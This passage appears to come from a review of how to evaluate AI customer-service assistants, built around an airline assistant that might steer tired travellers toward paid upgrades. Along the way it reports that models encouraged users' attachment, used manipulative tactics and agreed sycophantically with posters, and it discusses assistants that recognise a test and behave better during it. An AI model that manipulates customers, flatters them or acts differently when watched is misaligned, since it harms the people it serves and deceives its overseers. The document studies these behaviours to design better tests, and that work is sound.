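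*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulated computer user, with separate components for memory, perception and changing states such as sleepiness, effort and frustration. It compares one long simulated run with reports from 42 people. The relationships between states ranked in much the same order in the simulation as in people (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the links between states and behaviour were much less convincing. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated user tended to switch more, though that estimate could be due to chance. A simulation can therefore produce a believable report of tiredness but be wrong about how tiredness affects behaviour.

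Simulated users have also been poor substitutes for people in studies of trust. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to repeat a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulation's reliance rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between school subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. The simulations used older open models, so newer ones may do better.

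Some evidence supports the other side. Pilli and Nallur gave language models each participant's demographic details and chat transcript, then asked them to predict the participant's decision. Models from the GPT-4 family reproduced both the participants' biases and the way mental load changed them. But the decisions came from well-known psychology experiments, and the models may have learned the typical results from their training data, whereas no such results exist for the airline's new screen.

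Simulated users are therefore best used to test what the assistant does, and real people to test how customers respond. Even for testing the assistant, simulated users have a limitation, because they don't write like real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on airline and retail service tasks. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. An assistant that treats short, blunt messages as a sign of tiredness would almost never adapt to such a simulated user, so it would pass the test with its adaptation almost untested.

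Simulated customers also made the assistant's job easier by giving complete information and seldom pushing back. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Better instructions may not fix this. When a model was told how real customers behave, some features of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

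*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. A fatigue detector might also misread these speakers' spelling and phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For the airline, a few hundred real late-night conversations would show whether the assistant behaves the same way with real users as with simulated ones. Its behaviour might differ in either direction. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, for example, the AI used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

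The evaluator should also check that the simulated state is recognizable from the conversation. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, did this for personality. They used one model to play a person in crisis and different models to give advice and judge the conversation. The judges estimated the person's traits without seeing the assigned profile. In the best version, their estimates correlated with the profile at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the simulated person had received no profile.

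The second figure matters because the scenario alone revealed part of the answer. An airline test would likewise need simulated travellers who had missed the same flight but were not told to be tired. If judges could tell the two groups apart, that would confirm only that the travellers told to be tired sounded tired.

### Tests that last several turns

An assistant may behave well in its first reply and start pushing later, when the customer is worn down. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test this. A language model played four invented users in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight chatbot models. In some conversations, the user treated the chatbot as more and more human, grew attached to it or came to depend on it. In matched conversations, the same user did none of these. When the user did all three, six of the models encouraged the attachment significantly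 more than in the matched conversations, according to the main AI judge.

The airline version of the test would use two simulated travellers who make the same requests, one sounding more tired with each message and the other staying alert. The evaluator would record when the assistant stops mentioning the free options, how often it repeats the offer and whether it accepts a refusal.

Judging such conversations is harder than generating them. Singh and colleagues had two AI judges score every reply. The judges' overall scores for the 800 conversations correlated at 0.80, which many researchers would consider good, yet they led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. The judges used the low end of the scale differently, which a correlation doesn't reveal. The main judge was also the model that had played the users, so it might have had the same blind spots.

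An evaluator should rely where possible on outcomes that need no judgement, such as which option came first and whether its price was visible. For tone and pressure, two AI judges from different developers should score the same replies, and trained people should check a sample. If the judges disagree about the direction of an effect, the evaluator shouldn't average their scores and claim a result.

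### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant that recognises a test might treat tired customers better during it than in normal service. Singh and colleagues didn't tell the models they were being tested, and saw no sign in the replies that any of them suspected it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Realistic material makes a test harder to spot. With customers' permission, the evaluator could remove the names from real messages and replay them with their original typing errors and booking details. Comparing the test with the airline's logs is a better remedy. If the upgrade comes first for 20% of tired-sounding customers in the test but for 70% of similar customers in normal service, the test results don't describe what customers get, whatever the reason for the gap.

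### Why ratings can't replace the next-day choice

Asking customers whether the assistant was helpful can miss a problem, though it would be much easier. Most people whom Sabour and colleagues gave a manipulative adviser found it helpful, and research on emotional support suggests why this can happen.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more comforting. But the friend more often agreed with the poster's account of events and judgement of other people, while the therapist more often suggested another way of seeing the situation.

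The researchers then showed some of the replies to 94 adults without clinical training, who rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). In 30 instances, two clinically trained raters had both found that a reply agreed with the poster's interpretation or moral judgement, or heightened the emotion. When the untrained raters were asked to look for this, a majority noticed it in only 18 of those instances (60%).

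The trained raters often disagreed with each other about this behaviour too (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The untrained raters judged replies to other people's troubles, not their own. The study covered only first replies and didn't follow anyone afterwards. Agreeing with someone can also be the right response, for instance when they have been treated unfairly. The study is therefore good evidence that ratings miss differences in behaviour, but not that the friend's replies did harm.

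The same thing could easily happen at the airline. A traveller writes "I'll pay anything to get out of here". One assistant replies sympathetically and offers an upgrade, while another is equally sympathetic but mentions the free hotel room. A tired traveller who never learns about the room has no reason to rate the first assistant lower.

*What Users Cannot See* proposes several layers of evaluation. Users rate the experience, people with relevant training define and check specific behaviours, and AI judges look for those behaviours in large numbers of conversations. A sales assistant also needs the next-day choice as a layer, because the others don't measure what happened to the customer.

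An automatic record of success isn't a safe substitute either. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 33% of the conversations the benchmark marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the marked failures to be successes.

### A smaller version for an outside auditor

A consumer group can run a useful test in two steps, even though it can't choose the airline's screens, change what the assistant earns or contact its customers the next day.

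The group running the test first writes 40 pairs of messages. Both messages in a pair make the same request about the same kind of booking, but one is calm and tidy while the other sounds tired: short, misspelt and repetitive. The group sends both at the same hour from new accounts, in random order, and saves the screens without completing a purchase. If the upgrade appears first in response to 32 of the 40 tired-sounding messages and 12 of the 40 calm ones, the gap is 50 percentage points, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

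The group can't change the airline's incentives, but it can check flights where the upgrade has sold out. An assistant that shortens the list to help tired people should also shorten it when there is no upgrade to sell. If the short list appears only when upgrades are available, the group has good reason to suspect that it is meant to raise sales.

In the second step, the group shows the saved screens to 400 volunteers late in the evening. Half see the long list and half see the short one. The volunteers choose with a small bonus at stake, then choose again the next day. If regretted purchases rise from 4% to 14%, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 4 to 16 points, so a test of this size can detect serious harm. It would probably miss an increase of 2 or 3 points.

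This version leaves out the rested volunteers, so it can't show whether the short list would also mislead alert people. That matters less after the first step, because if only tired-sounding customers get a screen that causes regret, the airline's system is directing the harm at them even if the list would also mislead alert people.

The test can still miss an adaptation that depends on information the group can't imitate, such as the airline's record of who has just missed the last connection. To catch that, the group would need screenshots from travellers who really are stranded and from other passengers who contact the airline at the same hour.
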